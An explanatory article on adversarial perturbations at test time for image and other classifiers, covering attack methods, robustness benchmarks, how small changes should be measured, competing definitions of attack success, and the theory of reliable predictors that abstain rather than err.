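# Adversarial perturbations at test time and predictors that abstain instead of erring

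## Test-time attacks and the option to abstain

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or an email, and returns one label from a fixed list. Usually, a training algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its labels agree with those in a large set of labelled examples, called the training data. Engineers then measure the program's accuracy on test data, which they held back from training, and deploy it if it is accurate enough. On the easier benchmarks, an ordinary image classifier labels well over 90% of test images correctly.

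That figure assumes that nobody has tampered with the images. If somebody uses the classifier's weights to alter each image slightly, the classifier can get nearly all of them wrong. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a predictor answer wrongly, and researchers have spent more than a decade trying to build classifiers that answer such inputs correctly.

A second line of work lets the predictor abstain, meaning it returns "don't know" instead of a label. For some learning problems, theorists can prove that a predictor is right whenever it answers. An attacker can't cause such a predictor to make errors, but may still be able to cause it to abstain, possibly very often.

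### The attacker

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training, for instance by adding mislabelled messages to the mail a spam filter learns from. In an evasion attack, the only kind considered here, the filter is already trained and no longer changes, and the attacker rewrites the message they want to get past it.

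NIST also sorts attacks by the damage they do. An integrity violation makes the system produce wrong outputs, while an availability breakdown keeps people from getting timely and reliable service. NIST classes evasion as an integrity violation, which makes sense for a classifier that must always answer. But if the classifier may abstain, the same kind of small change can make it withhold an answer, which is much more like an availability breakdown.

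A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Security proofs usually assume a white-box attacker, because a defence that depends on secret weights fails once they leak.

The change itself must also be limited, because otherwise anyone could get a cat photograph labelled "dog" by swapping in a photograph of a dog. The usual limit is a perturbation radius r. Given a distance d(x, z) between two inputs, the attacker may replace the natural input x with any z for which d(x, z) ≤ r. The set of all such z is the perturbation ball of radius r around x. For images, the most common distance is the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate (one colour value of one pixel). Researchers generally choose r small enough that the change is imperceptible, meaning roughly that a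 person would still give the image the same label.

### Why tiny changes add up

The simplest case is a linear classifier applied to an image with 3,000 coordinates, each between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and labels the image "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative.

Suppose the attacker can change each coordinate by at most 0.01, about two and a half steps on the 256-step scale of digital images. To raise the score, the attacker adds 0.01 wherever the weight is positive and subtracts 0.01 wherever it is negative. Each coordinate then adds 0.01 times the absolute value of its weight, so the score rises by 0.01 times the sum of the absolute weights. Reversing the signs lowers the score by the same amount. No other change within the limit moves the score further, because each coordinate already contributes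 as much as it can.

Suppose the weights have an average absolute value of 0.1. Their absolute values then sum to 300, and the score moves by 3. A cat image's score drops from a comfortable 2 to −1, and the classifier labels the image "dog".

Random noise of the same size has little effect. If each sign is chosen at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and with equal weights the typical shift is 0.01 × 0.1 × √3,000, or about 0.055. The chosen change produces a shift about 55 times as large. With 30 coordinates instead of 3,000, and the same average weight, the worst shift would be only 0.03, and the image would still be classified as a cat.

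Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument and tested it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier erred on 1.6% of the unaltered digits, and on 99% when every pixel was moved by 0.25 in the worst direction. The images are nearly pure black and white, so people can still read the digits after a change of a quarter of the full pixel range.

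Close to any given input, a neural network's score behaves approximately like a weighted sum, with the gradient as the weights. The gradient gives, for each coordinate, how fast the network's loss (its penalty for a wrong answer) rises as that coordinate rises. An attacker with white-box access can easily compute it with the same procedure used to train networks. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step, moving every coordinate by r in the direction of its gradient's sign. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and pulling the point back to the perturbation ball whenever it lands outside. Attackers often run it several times from random starting points and keep the result that is worst for the network.

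### From PDF files to a leaderboard

Spammers were padding their messages with innocent words to evade filters long before anyone attacked a deep network. Research on evasion also began with security software, and its methods at first worked only on linear classifiers and a few other simple kinds. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to attack nonlinear classifiers as well. Their main target was a detector that identified malicious PDF files by counting about a hundred keywords. They let the attacker only add keywords, because removing content from a PDF tends to break it. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get almost any malicious file past a linear detector tuned to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files.

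Two other results in that paper still hold up. In one test, an attacker who knew neither the weights nor the training data collected 100 files, asked the detector to label them, trained a copy on the answers and attacked the copy. The success rate was only slightly lower than with full knowledge. In another test, the attack failed much more often against neural networks than against linear detectors, because the networks' gradients were nearly flat across large regions and the attack stalled. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the altered file towards known harmless ones, the attack evaded the networks too. An attack may fail only because it is a poor one, and many defences proposed since then seemed robust until someone tried a better attack.

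Later the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and brought the problem to deep image classifiers. For every network and every image they tried, they found a nearly invisible change that produced a wrong label. They could make AlexNet, a leading network of the day, label a variety of pictures "ostrich". Many adversarial examples also fooled networks with different designs or different training data, which weakens secrecy as a defense. Digits with adversarial changes were never labeled correctly, while digits under random noise roughly sixteen times as large still got the right label about half the time, even though people could hardly read them.

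Szegedy and colleagues thought of adversarial examples as rare pockets in the space of inputs, hard to hit by chance. The linear account came a year later and yielded an attack fast enough to use during training. Adversarial training attacks the network as it learns and trains it to label the attacked inputs correctly. In the 2014 experiments on digits, it cut one network's error under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

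A network that withstands one step may still fall to many. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the problem down as a contest between a minimum and a maximum. The inner player picks the change within the ball that makes the loss as large as possible, and the outer player picks the weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average:

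min over weights of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over z with d(x, z) ≤ r of loss(z, y) ]

If the worst-case loss in the ball is small, no allowed change can make the network err. Nobody can compute this loss exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. They restarted the attack up to 100,000 times on single images and always ended at similar losses, which they took as evidence that gradient methods would not find a much higher loss. Their network kept 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach".

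The public leaderboard RobustBench now runs AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, against every entry. On CIFAR-10, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after the attack. An ordinary network on the list has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The 2017 network scores 87.14% and 44.04%. The top-ranked network, which Bartoldson and colleagues built for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), scores 93.68% and 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranked it first.

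So the attacker can make the best network misclassify about 20 in every 100 images, on top of the 6 it gets wrong anyway. The defence also lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks with the best ordinary one, which reaches 99.5% accuracy, and found that they trailed it by 12 percentage points on average. Part of that gap comes from older or weaker designs, and the average gap was 7.6 points against ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

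These robust accuracies are upper bounds, since a better attack can only lower them. One entry first scored 75.28%, above the current leader, but dropped to 73.10% when evaluators used an attack that got around its unusual component. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a randomized network, but it used a version of AutoAttack made for such networks, so the number does not belong in the same ranking. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe robustness to small bounded perturbations as a "toy" problem that is still largely unsolved.

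Some of the shortfall may come from the images rather than the networks. When Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that their best network got wrong, people failed on many of them too. The attack had spoiled those images while staying within its allowed perturbation size. Abstaining on such an image seems better than giving it any label.

### A third outcome

A hospital might use a program to check chest scans. If the program labels a scan healthy when it shows a tumour, the patient may die. If it abstains, a doctor spends ten minutes reading the scan. If we assign a loss of 100 to a wrong answer and 5 to a referral, the program should answer only where its chance of error is below 5%, because above that the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from a referral. These two losses are invented, and people at a real hospital would disagree about them.

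Now suppose an attacker can alter a thousand scans. A program that must always answer, and that the attacker can cause to make 250 errors, costs 25,000. A second program that is never wrong when it answers, but that the attacker can make abstain on 600 scans, costs 3,000. Having doctors read all thousand scans costs 5,000. The second program is the best of the three options, and even if the attacker could make it abstain on every scan, the hospital would be no worse off than with doctors alone.

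That comfort depends on the doctors having time for the referrals. If the hospital has staff for only a hundred a day, a flood of abstentions delays everyone, including patients whose scans nobody altered. It also depends on what the application does when the predictor abstains. If a mail system delivers every attachment on which its malware filter abstains, a forced abstention helps the malware's author as much as an error would.

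Suppose the linear classifier abstains whenever its score lies between −1.5 and 1.5. The cat image had a score of 2, and an attacker with r = 0.01 could lower that by 3, to −1. That score used to produce the label "dog" and now produces an abstention. To get "dog", the attacker has to bring the score below −1.5, which takes a change of more than about 0.0117 per coordinate and so exceeds r. But the attacker can easily force an abstention, which takes a drop of only 0.5, or a change of about 0.0017 per coordinate.

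Abstaining within a band around the decision boundary protects only images that start far enough on the correct side of the boundary. In neural networks, low confidence is also a poor warning sign. One of the networks that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked in 2014 gave its wrong answers with an average confidence of 97.6%, so a rule that abstained when confidence was low would have missed most of them. By contrast, a reliable predictor is right whenever it does not abstain, provided that stated assumptions about the problem and the training data hold.

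### Two abstention rates

A program that abstains on every input never makes a mistake under any attack, but nobody would use it. Rando and colleagues describe the same problem in language models, where a defence that refuses every request yields a "safe-but-useless" model. Any evaluation under attack therefore has to report both how often the predictor errs and how often it abstains.

The clean abstention rate is the share of unperturbed inputs on which the predictor abstains. If h(x) is the predictor's output on an input x drawn from the natural distribution, this rate is

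Pr[ h(x) = "don't know" ].

The forced abstention rate at radius r is the share of natural inputs that some perturbation within r can turn into an abstention:

Pr[ there is a z with d(x, z) ≤ r and h(z) = "don't know" ].

The attacker may also leave the input unchanged, so the forced rate includes the inputs on which the predictor already abstains. It is therefore never lower than the clean rate, and it never decreases as r grows.

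The forced abstention rate can be much higher than the clean rate. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over the line from 0 to 1, and a predictor abstains on 1% of them. If that 1% is a single stretch of length 0.01 somewhere in the middle, an attacker with r = 0.005 can also force abstention on inputs within 0.005 of either end of the stretch, so the forced rate is 2%. If the stretch is instead cut into 100 slivers spaced evenly, 0.01 apart, the clean rate is still 1%, but every point on the line is within 0.005 of a sliver, so the forced rate is 100%.

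So a low clean abstention rate does not by itself guarantee a low forced abstention rate. Learning theory has good tools for bounding the clean rate, but the forced rate depends on the shape of the region where the predictor abstains and how close natural inputs lie to it. The central question is how large the forced abstention rate of a reliable predictor must be, given the radius r, the kind of labelling rule to be learned and the amount of training data.

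The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a public funder of AI safety research, includes related questions in the research agenda for its Alignment Project. One part of the agenda, AISI's *Learning Theory*, has a heading for adversarial and worst-case robustness. AISI argues that good average performance is not enough in medicine, law or policy-making, where even a single error could cause substantial harm. One open question is how much theory can establish about the largest harm a system's mistakes could cause, under given assumptions about the attacker's power.

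Abstention also comes up in scalable oversight, the problem of rewarding the right behaviour in AI systems when people cannot efficiently judge it themselves. AISI asks for methods that let a system pass on unsafe or low-confidence items while the overseer still learns as much as possible and overall regret, the usefulness lost compared with the best available course of action, stays bounded. It also asks whether an oversight method can abstain on unsafe questions and still guarantee bounded regret, and it knows of no prior work on this question. One reason it asks is that an adversarial setting might also influence the overseeing model. A bound on regret would then have to cover the abstentions an attacker can force as well as those that occur without an attack.

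## What counts as a small change and what counts as an error

To measure robust accuracy, evaluators alter a photograph of a horse and count an error if the network no longer labels it "horse". This is fair only if the altered photograph still shows a horse, which researchers usually make plausible by keeping the change small. Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023) point out in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* that both practical and theoretical studies often skip the question of how to model an imperceptible change and go straight to defending against a fixed type of attack.

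The definition of an error also matters for a predictor that may abstain, because its guarantee is that it is right whenever it answers. If an attacker's change can alter the true label, the guarantee must specify whether "right" means the old label or the new one.

### Norms as stand-ins for the eye

Write δ for the altered input minus the original, with one number δᵢ for each coordinate. Researchers mostly measure the size of δ with one of two norms. L-infinity is another name for the maximum norm used on the leaderboard, and L2 is ordinary straight-line distance:

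L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … )

The L-infinity and L2 norms can rank two changes in opposite order, and neither depends on what the picture shows. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1. If the attacker changes one of them from 0 to 1, both norms equal 1. If the attacker instead shifts all 3,072 by 8/255, the L-infinity norm is only 0.031 but the L2 norm is 1.74.

Norms are popular because they are easy to work with. An attack program can stay within an L-infinity radius just by clipping each coordinate. The usual radius is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

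People can often see a change of 8/255 if they know to look for it. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged which bird photographs an attack had altered. They did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255, but spotted a majority of the altered images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. Other studies found lower rates. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared altered and unaltered faces side by side. They performed at chance level at 4/255 and were correct 60.8% of the time at 8/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people flagged 27.4% of altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

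The pattern of the change probably explains part of this spread. The 2026 study also had ten people view 40 images each, produced by four attacks at a radius of 16 steps, and pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% from each of two others.

But people can notice a change and still recognize what is in the picture. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six participants viewed photographs overlaid with geometric masks, at a setting that had fooled some networks especially often. They still chose the right class out of ten more than 93% of the time. So although people can see noise at 8/255, the premise fails only when the change leads them to give a different label.

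### Harmless changes that norms rate as large

Hardly anyone would notice if a photograph of a black-and-white fence were shifted one pixel to the right. But wherever black meets white, a pixel value changes between 0 and 1, so the L-infinity distance is 1, about 32 times the usual radius of 8/255. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that small shifts and rotations fool leading classifiers. Training on shifted and rotated copies helped relatively little, and gradient methods could not reliably find the worst rotation or shift. A network that withstands every change within that radius may therefore still fail on a slightly tilted photograph.

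Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, give a more extreme case. They added noise, motion blur and heavy saturation to a photograph of a rose hip, each with an L-infinity norm of 240/255, nearly the whole range of pixel values. All three pictures still showed a rose hip. A fourth change of the same size turned the picture into something of another class, so no radius can admit the first three changes and exclude the fourth.

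Their alternative takes direction into account. For each photograph, they take the directions towards training images with other labels. In each direction, they measure how far a change goes as a fraction of the distance at which the label would change, and they rate the change by the largest fraction. Calculating this rating exactly requires knowing the true labelling rule everywhere, so in practice they estimate it from the training images.

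Another approach is to train a neural network to judge similarity the way people do, but attackers can fool that network too. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) notes this weakness in two widely used measures, LPIPS and DreamSim, and reduces it by building the measure from adversarially trained networks. However, this still defines a small change using neural networks, the technology whose weakness the definition was supposed to measure.

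*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines a distance as aligned with human labels if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Anyone who had such a distance could store one labelled example of each class and give every new input the label of the nearest stored example. That example would always belong to the right class, so this classifier would never err. Finding an aligned distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification problem perfectly.

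### Changes within the radius that alter the label

The opposite failure is easiest to see with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. In the slides for *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) shows a 7 and a 9 that are only 3.21 apart in L2. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 leaves digits readable but gives an L2 distance of 7. So the 7 is closer in L2 to that 9 than to a noisy copy of itself. The L-infinity norm does better here, since the 7 is 0.996 from the 9 and only 0.25 from the noisy copy.

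But L-infinity distance also fails as a measure of small changes once the radius is large enough. A small change can then alter the true label while the network keeps its old answer. This is called an invariance-based adversarial example, the reverse of an ordinary one, in which the network's answer changes while the true label stays the same.

Tramèr and colleagues built such examples from 100 randomly chosen MNIST digits. For each one, a program found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within the radius. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. The researchers counted an alteration as successful when at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. The program succeeded on 21% of the digits at an L-infinity radius of 0.3 and on 37% at 0.4. One of the researchers also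 altered 50 digits by hand and succeeded 88% of the time at 0.4. People labelled 98 of the 100 untouched digits unanimously.

Tramèr and colleagues then tried the altered digits on a network whose answer provably matched the test label for 87% of the test digits under any change up to 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people on only 63%. On the hand-altered digits, it agreed with them on 12%. The proof was correct, but it only guaranteed a match with the original labels, and many of the digits had turned into other digits.

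Training for robustness made this failure worse. Among the digits that people relabelled at radius 0.3, an undefended network predicted the new label for 33%, while a network adversarially trained at that radius predicted it for none.

For any image, there is a smallest distance at which a change can alter its true label, and under a misaligned norm some larger changes are harmless. If engineers train a network to resist only changes below this distance, it may still err on the larger harmless ones. Once they train it to resist changes beyond this distance, it has to keep the old label on an image whose true label has changed, so no single radius avoids both problems.

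Accuracy on ordinary test data does not reveal the second problem. MNIST digits are all centred and upright, and almost none lie halfway between a 3 and a 5, so a network can be far too insensitive on such images and still get excellent test accuracy.

### Do people misread photographs at 8/255?

The MNIST radii are about ten times 8/255, the usual radius for photographs. The most direct evidence at 8/255 comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the study that produced the leading CIFAR-10 network. Three of the researchers and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the whole test set. For 39% of the invalid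 images, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network.

If people got all the other test images right, their average accuracy under this attack would be 90.46%. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

A reader would be right not to rely on the exact figures, because there were only three raters, all from the research team, and CIFAR-10 images are tiny and sometimes unclear even before an attack.

 

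However, the raters' accuracy fell by about a quarter between the clean and attacked versions of the same images, so the attack itself caused much of the confusion.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes a similar effect, though only as an anecdote. A lecture audience saw two images altered within 8/255 and chose from a short list of classes. Like the network under attack, they mostly mistook a house for a road and a sea for a mountain. Fort had been checking a report that an attack had broken the network's defence. In each round, the attack code measured the radius from the already altered image instead of the original, so the radius did not limit the total change, which reached as much as 160/255.

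*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports a much larger experiment on ImageNet photographs. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. Changes guided by an ordinary network hardly affected their answers, but when an adversarially trained network guided the changes, at an L2 radius of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. Such changes could also steer people towards an animal chosen in advance, with 60% success against 11% by chance. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference. The radius was generous, though, equivalent to changing every colour value by about 20/255 if spread evenly over the picture.

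These results suggest that the premise is weakest for the best-defended networks. Changes that mean nothing to people can fool an ordinary network. Once training has removed that weakness, the changes that still fool the network are more often ones that people also see.

Much smaller changes can influence people without altering the label. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed participants two altered versions of the same picture and asked questions such as which looked more like a cat. At a radius of 2 colour steps, people chose the version that the attack had pushed towards the class named in the question 52% of the time. A network that had not been used to make the images did so 85.3% of the time. When asked to name what a picture showed, people made relatively few errors even at 16 steps.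 *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* is more sceptical about shared perception. In its experiments, agreement between people and networks depended on the choice of images and answer options, and fell to nearly chance level once the researchers controlled for these.

A network that resists small changes may still draw category boundaries in different places than people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images, on each of which two of four robust ImageNet networks gave different answers, and had 60 people choose between the two answers. Other people's majority vote predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time, while each of the four networks matched it only about half the time. The networks had to average about 50%, because only one in each pair could match the person's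 choice, so the informative result is that none of the four did clearly better than the rest. Seventeen other robust networks, not used to make the images, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, whereas people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of the seventeen were no closer to people than the others.

### Four definitions of a successful attack

Since a small change sometimes alters the true label, "the predictor made an error" can mean several things. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) defines four losses, each equal to 1 if the attacker can succeed and 0 otherwise. Labels are 0 or 1. In the definitions, h*(x) is the true label of the original input x, and h(z) is the predictor's answer on an altered input z within radius r of x.

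Under the constrained adversary loss, the attacker may use only changes that preserve the true label. The attacker succeeds if some z has

h*(z) = h*(x) and h(z) ≠ h*(z).

Under the true label loss, the attacker may use any change within the radius, and the predictor has to give the true label of the altered input. The attacker succeeds if some z has

h(z) ≠ h*(z).

Under the stability loss, the predictor has to give the label of the original input. The attacker succeeds if some z has

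h(z) ≠ h*(x).

The incentive-aware loss uses the same test as the stability loss, but the attacker alters an input only if its true label is 0. Label 1 is the outcome people want, such as loan approval, and an applicant who deserves approval has no reason to tamper with the application.

Suppose loan applicants have scores between 0 and 1, and the true label is 1 for scores of 0.5 or higher. An applicant with a score of 0.49 should be refused, but raises the score to 0.51. The predictor then outputs 1. Under the constrained adversary loss, the attack fails because changes that alter the true label aren't allowed. It also fails under the true label loss, because 1 is the correct label for 0.51. It succeeds under the stability loss, because the original label was 0, and under the incentive-aware loss, because the applicant also had a reason to cheat.

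Varying the numbers separates the definitions further:

| Original | Altered | Prediction | Constrained adversary | True label | Stability | Incentive-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 1 | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | fails | succeeds | fails | fails |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0 | fails | fails | succeeds | fails |
| 0.48 | 0.49 | 1 | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

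The second row is the situation of the altered MNIST digits: the predictor keeps the old label after the true one has changed.

Under the stability loss, even the true rule can make errors. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and r is 0.02, an attacker can push about 4% of applicants across the threshold, and the true rule then gives them a different label from their original one. No predictor that always answers can avoid such errors entirely, because an attacker can move both 0.49 and 0.51 to 0.50, and a single answer at 0.50 can't match both original labels. A predictor can only avoid a wrong label there by abstaining, so the choice of loss also affects where a reliable predictor has to abstain.

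Some of these forms of robustness imply others. A predictor that is robust at x under the true label loss is also robust at x under the constrained adversary loss, under which the attacker has fewer options. Robustness under the stability loss implies robustness under the incentive-aware loss for the same reason. Stability robustness also implies robustness under the constrained adversary loss, because when the true label stays the same, a prediction that matches the original label also matches the new one. But stability robustness and true label robustness do not imply each other, as the first two rows of the table show.

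If no allowed change alters the true label, then h*(z) = h*(x) for every z within the radius. The restriction on the constrained adversary then excludes nothing, so the constrained adversary, true label and stability losses are equal. The incentive-aware loss can still differ because it ignores attacks on inputs whose label is 1.

This assumption holds almost literally for some attacks on text. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes attacks that insert zero-width characters, which software reads but which take up no space on the screen. In 2018 a security firm found phishers hiding them in malicious links to get past Microsoft's filters. The altered link looks the same to the reader and is just as malicious. Whether such characters stay invisible depends on the display, though. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control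 and formatting characters and found 130 that stayed invisible in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, but it warns that some may show up in certain browsers or editors.

The losses also differ in which labels are needed to measure them. For a given change, the stability and incentive-aware losses require only the original label, which the training data supplies. The other two require the true label of the altered input, which usually nobody has recorded. Leaderboards therefore report stability, and researchers have to ask people whether the old label is still correct for an altered image, as Tramèr et al. and Bartoldson et al. did.

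The right loss depends on what the label describes. If an attacker erases a tumour from a patient's scan, the patient still has the tumour, so the loss should use the original label. If a sender rewrites a fraudulent email until it is harmless, a filter that lets it through has made no mistake, so the true label loss fits better.

None of the four definitions covers how to count an abstention. Lechner and colleagues propose a loss that penalises abstaining on an unaltered input but not on an altered one. A predictor that labels every unaltered input correctly and abstains on everything else would have a loss of zero, although an attacker could make it abstain with almost any change. The loss therefore has to be read alongside the forced abstention rate.

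## Predictors that answer only when they must be right

A finite set of examples cannot determine the label of an input outside the set, so theorists have to assume something about the labelling rule to guarantee that a learned predictor is right. They usually assume that the true rule, h*, belongs to a hypothesis class H, the set of all rules the learner treats as possible. They call a problem realizable if it meets this assumption. In the loan example, H could contain all threshold rules, each of which approves applicants who score at least some number t.

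### Reliable, and also useful

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, asked for a learner that produces a program with three possible answers: "yes", "no" and "I don't know". They called the learner reliable if its program says "yes" only when the true label is yes, and "no" only when it is no. A program that always says "I don't know" would meet this definition, so they also required the program to be useful, meaning that with high probability over the training examples, its clean abstention rate (the share of natural inputs on which it abstains) is at most a small ε.

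They needed this for a scheme that teaches a complicated concept in small lessons, such as the definition of a dependent for US income tax. The first lessons cover simpler parts, such as whether somebody is the taxpayer's child or parent, and later lessons build the definition out of these parts. If the learner got an early part slightly wrong, its mistakes would corrupt the data for the later lessons. It therefore keeps every formula for a part that fits the examples, rather than choosing one, and uses an example in a later lesson only if, for each earlier part, all the kept formulas agree on it.

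*Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) notes that other researchers have since studied the same model as "confident learning" and "perfect selective classification". The term "perfect selective classification" comes from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They describe a predictor by its coverage, which is 1 minus the clean abstention rate, and its risk, which is its error rate on the inputs it answers. A perfect selective classifier has zero risk with certainty, whatever the distribution of inputs and whichever rule in H is the true one.

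### The algorithm and two proofs

The algorithm is short:

1. Keep every rule in H that labels all the training examples correctly. These rules form the version space.
2. Given an input x, compare the labels that the rules in the version space give it.
3. If they all give the same label, answer with it. Otherwise, abstain.

The inputs on which all these rules agree form the agreement region, and the rest form the disagreement region.

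This predictor never errs. The true rule h* belongs to H and labels every training example correctly, so it is in the version space. If every rule in the version space gives x the same label, that is the label h* gives, so the answer is right.

No other reliable predictor can answer on more inputs. Suppose another predictor answers on some x in the disagreement region. Two rules in the version space label x differently, so at least one of them, say h₂, disagrees with that answer. If h₂ were the true rule, the training labels would be the same, because h₂ fits all of them, and the predictor would give the same answer, which would be wrong. A predictor that is right under every rule in H whenever it answers therefore has to abstain on x.

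The second proof relies on the requirement that the predictor be certain. A predictor allowed to fail on a small share of training sets could sometimes answer more often, but this doesn't always help much. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) notes that even relaxed versions of the problem can require exponentially many examples.

The predictor does not need to list the version space, which is usually infinite. El-Yaniv and Wiener add x to the training data with label 1 and check whether any rule in H fits, then do the same with label 0. The predictor abstains exactly when both labels fit. For linear classifiers, each check tests whether a flat boundary can separate two sets of points, which a computer can determine efficiently. For many other classes, finding a rule that fits is hard, and the predictor has to do it twice for every new input.

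### A threshold learned from 199 examples

Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the true cutoff is 0.5. The learner is given the scores and correct labels of 199 past applicants, but not the cutoff. If the highest refused score is 0.497 and the lowest approved score is 0.504, the cutoff must lie between them. The predictor refuses everyone at 0.497 or below, approves everyone at 0.504 or above, and abstains in between, so its clean abstention rate is 0.7%.

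To find the average rate over all training sets, draw m + 1 applicants instead of m, set one aside at random and train on the rest. The predictor abstains on the applicant set aside only if no other applicant's score lies between theirs and the cutoff. At most two of the m + 1 applicants are in this position, one on each side. The chance of having set aside one of them is at most 2/(m + 1), so

expected clean abstention rate ≤ 2/(m + 1).

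For m = 199 the bound is 1%, and the true average is almost exactly 1% when the cutoff is in the middle. The average gap between neighbouring scores is half as long, but a longer gap is more likely to contain the cutoff. The argument doesn't depend on the scores being evenly spread, so the bound holds for any distribution from which the applicants are drawn independently.

*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) gives a general bound on the expected clean abstention rate. If n is the size of the smallest subset of a training set that gives the same version space as the whole set, the expected rate is at most the average of n over training sets of size m + 1, divided by m + 1. For thresholds, n is at most 2.

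### What determines the clean abstention rate

For a finite class of N rules, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that, with probability at least 1 − p over the training examples,

clean abstention rate ≤ (N ln 2 + ln(1/p)) / m.

An ordinary learner picks any rule that fits and always answers. The standard bound on its error has ln N in place of N ln 2. With 1,000 rules, 10,000 examples and p = 0.05, the ordinary learner errs on at most 0.1% of inputs, while the reliable predictor may abstain on up to 7%. El-Yaniv and Wiener also showed that, for some classes, no reliable predictor can improve on the abstention bound by more than a constant factor.

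A small example shows why. Suppose a company has 1,000 files, and the learner knows that at most one is malware. In fact, none is. The learner sees 1,000 random draws from the files, with repeats, all labelled harmless. About 37% of the files never come up. Any one of these could be the malware, so the reliable predictor abstains on all of them. An ordinary learner that calls every file harmless makes no errors.

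*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) measures this difficulty with the star number. Take a rule h₀ and a set of inputs such that, for each input in the set, H contains a rule that disagrees with h₀ on that input and agrees with it on the rest of the set. The star number s is the size of the largest such set over all choices of h₀. In the malware example, h₀ calls every file harmless and s is 1,000. If h₀ is the true rule, the learner can rule out each alternative only by seeing the one file on which it differs from h₀.

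Hanneke showed that, for any distribution of inputs, with probability at least 1 − p,

clean abstention rate ≤ (21s + 16 ln(3/p)) / m.

Thresholds have s = 2. For 199 examples and p = 0.05, the formula gives a rate of 54%, but in the loan example 95% of training sets give a rate below about 2.4%. So the formula is useful for showing how the rate shrinks as m grows, but not for predicting the rate from a small training set.

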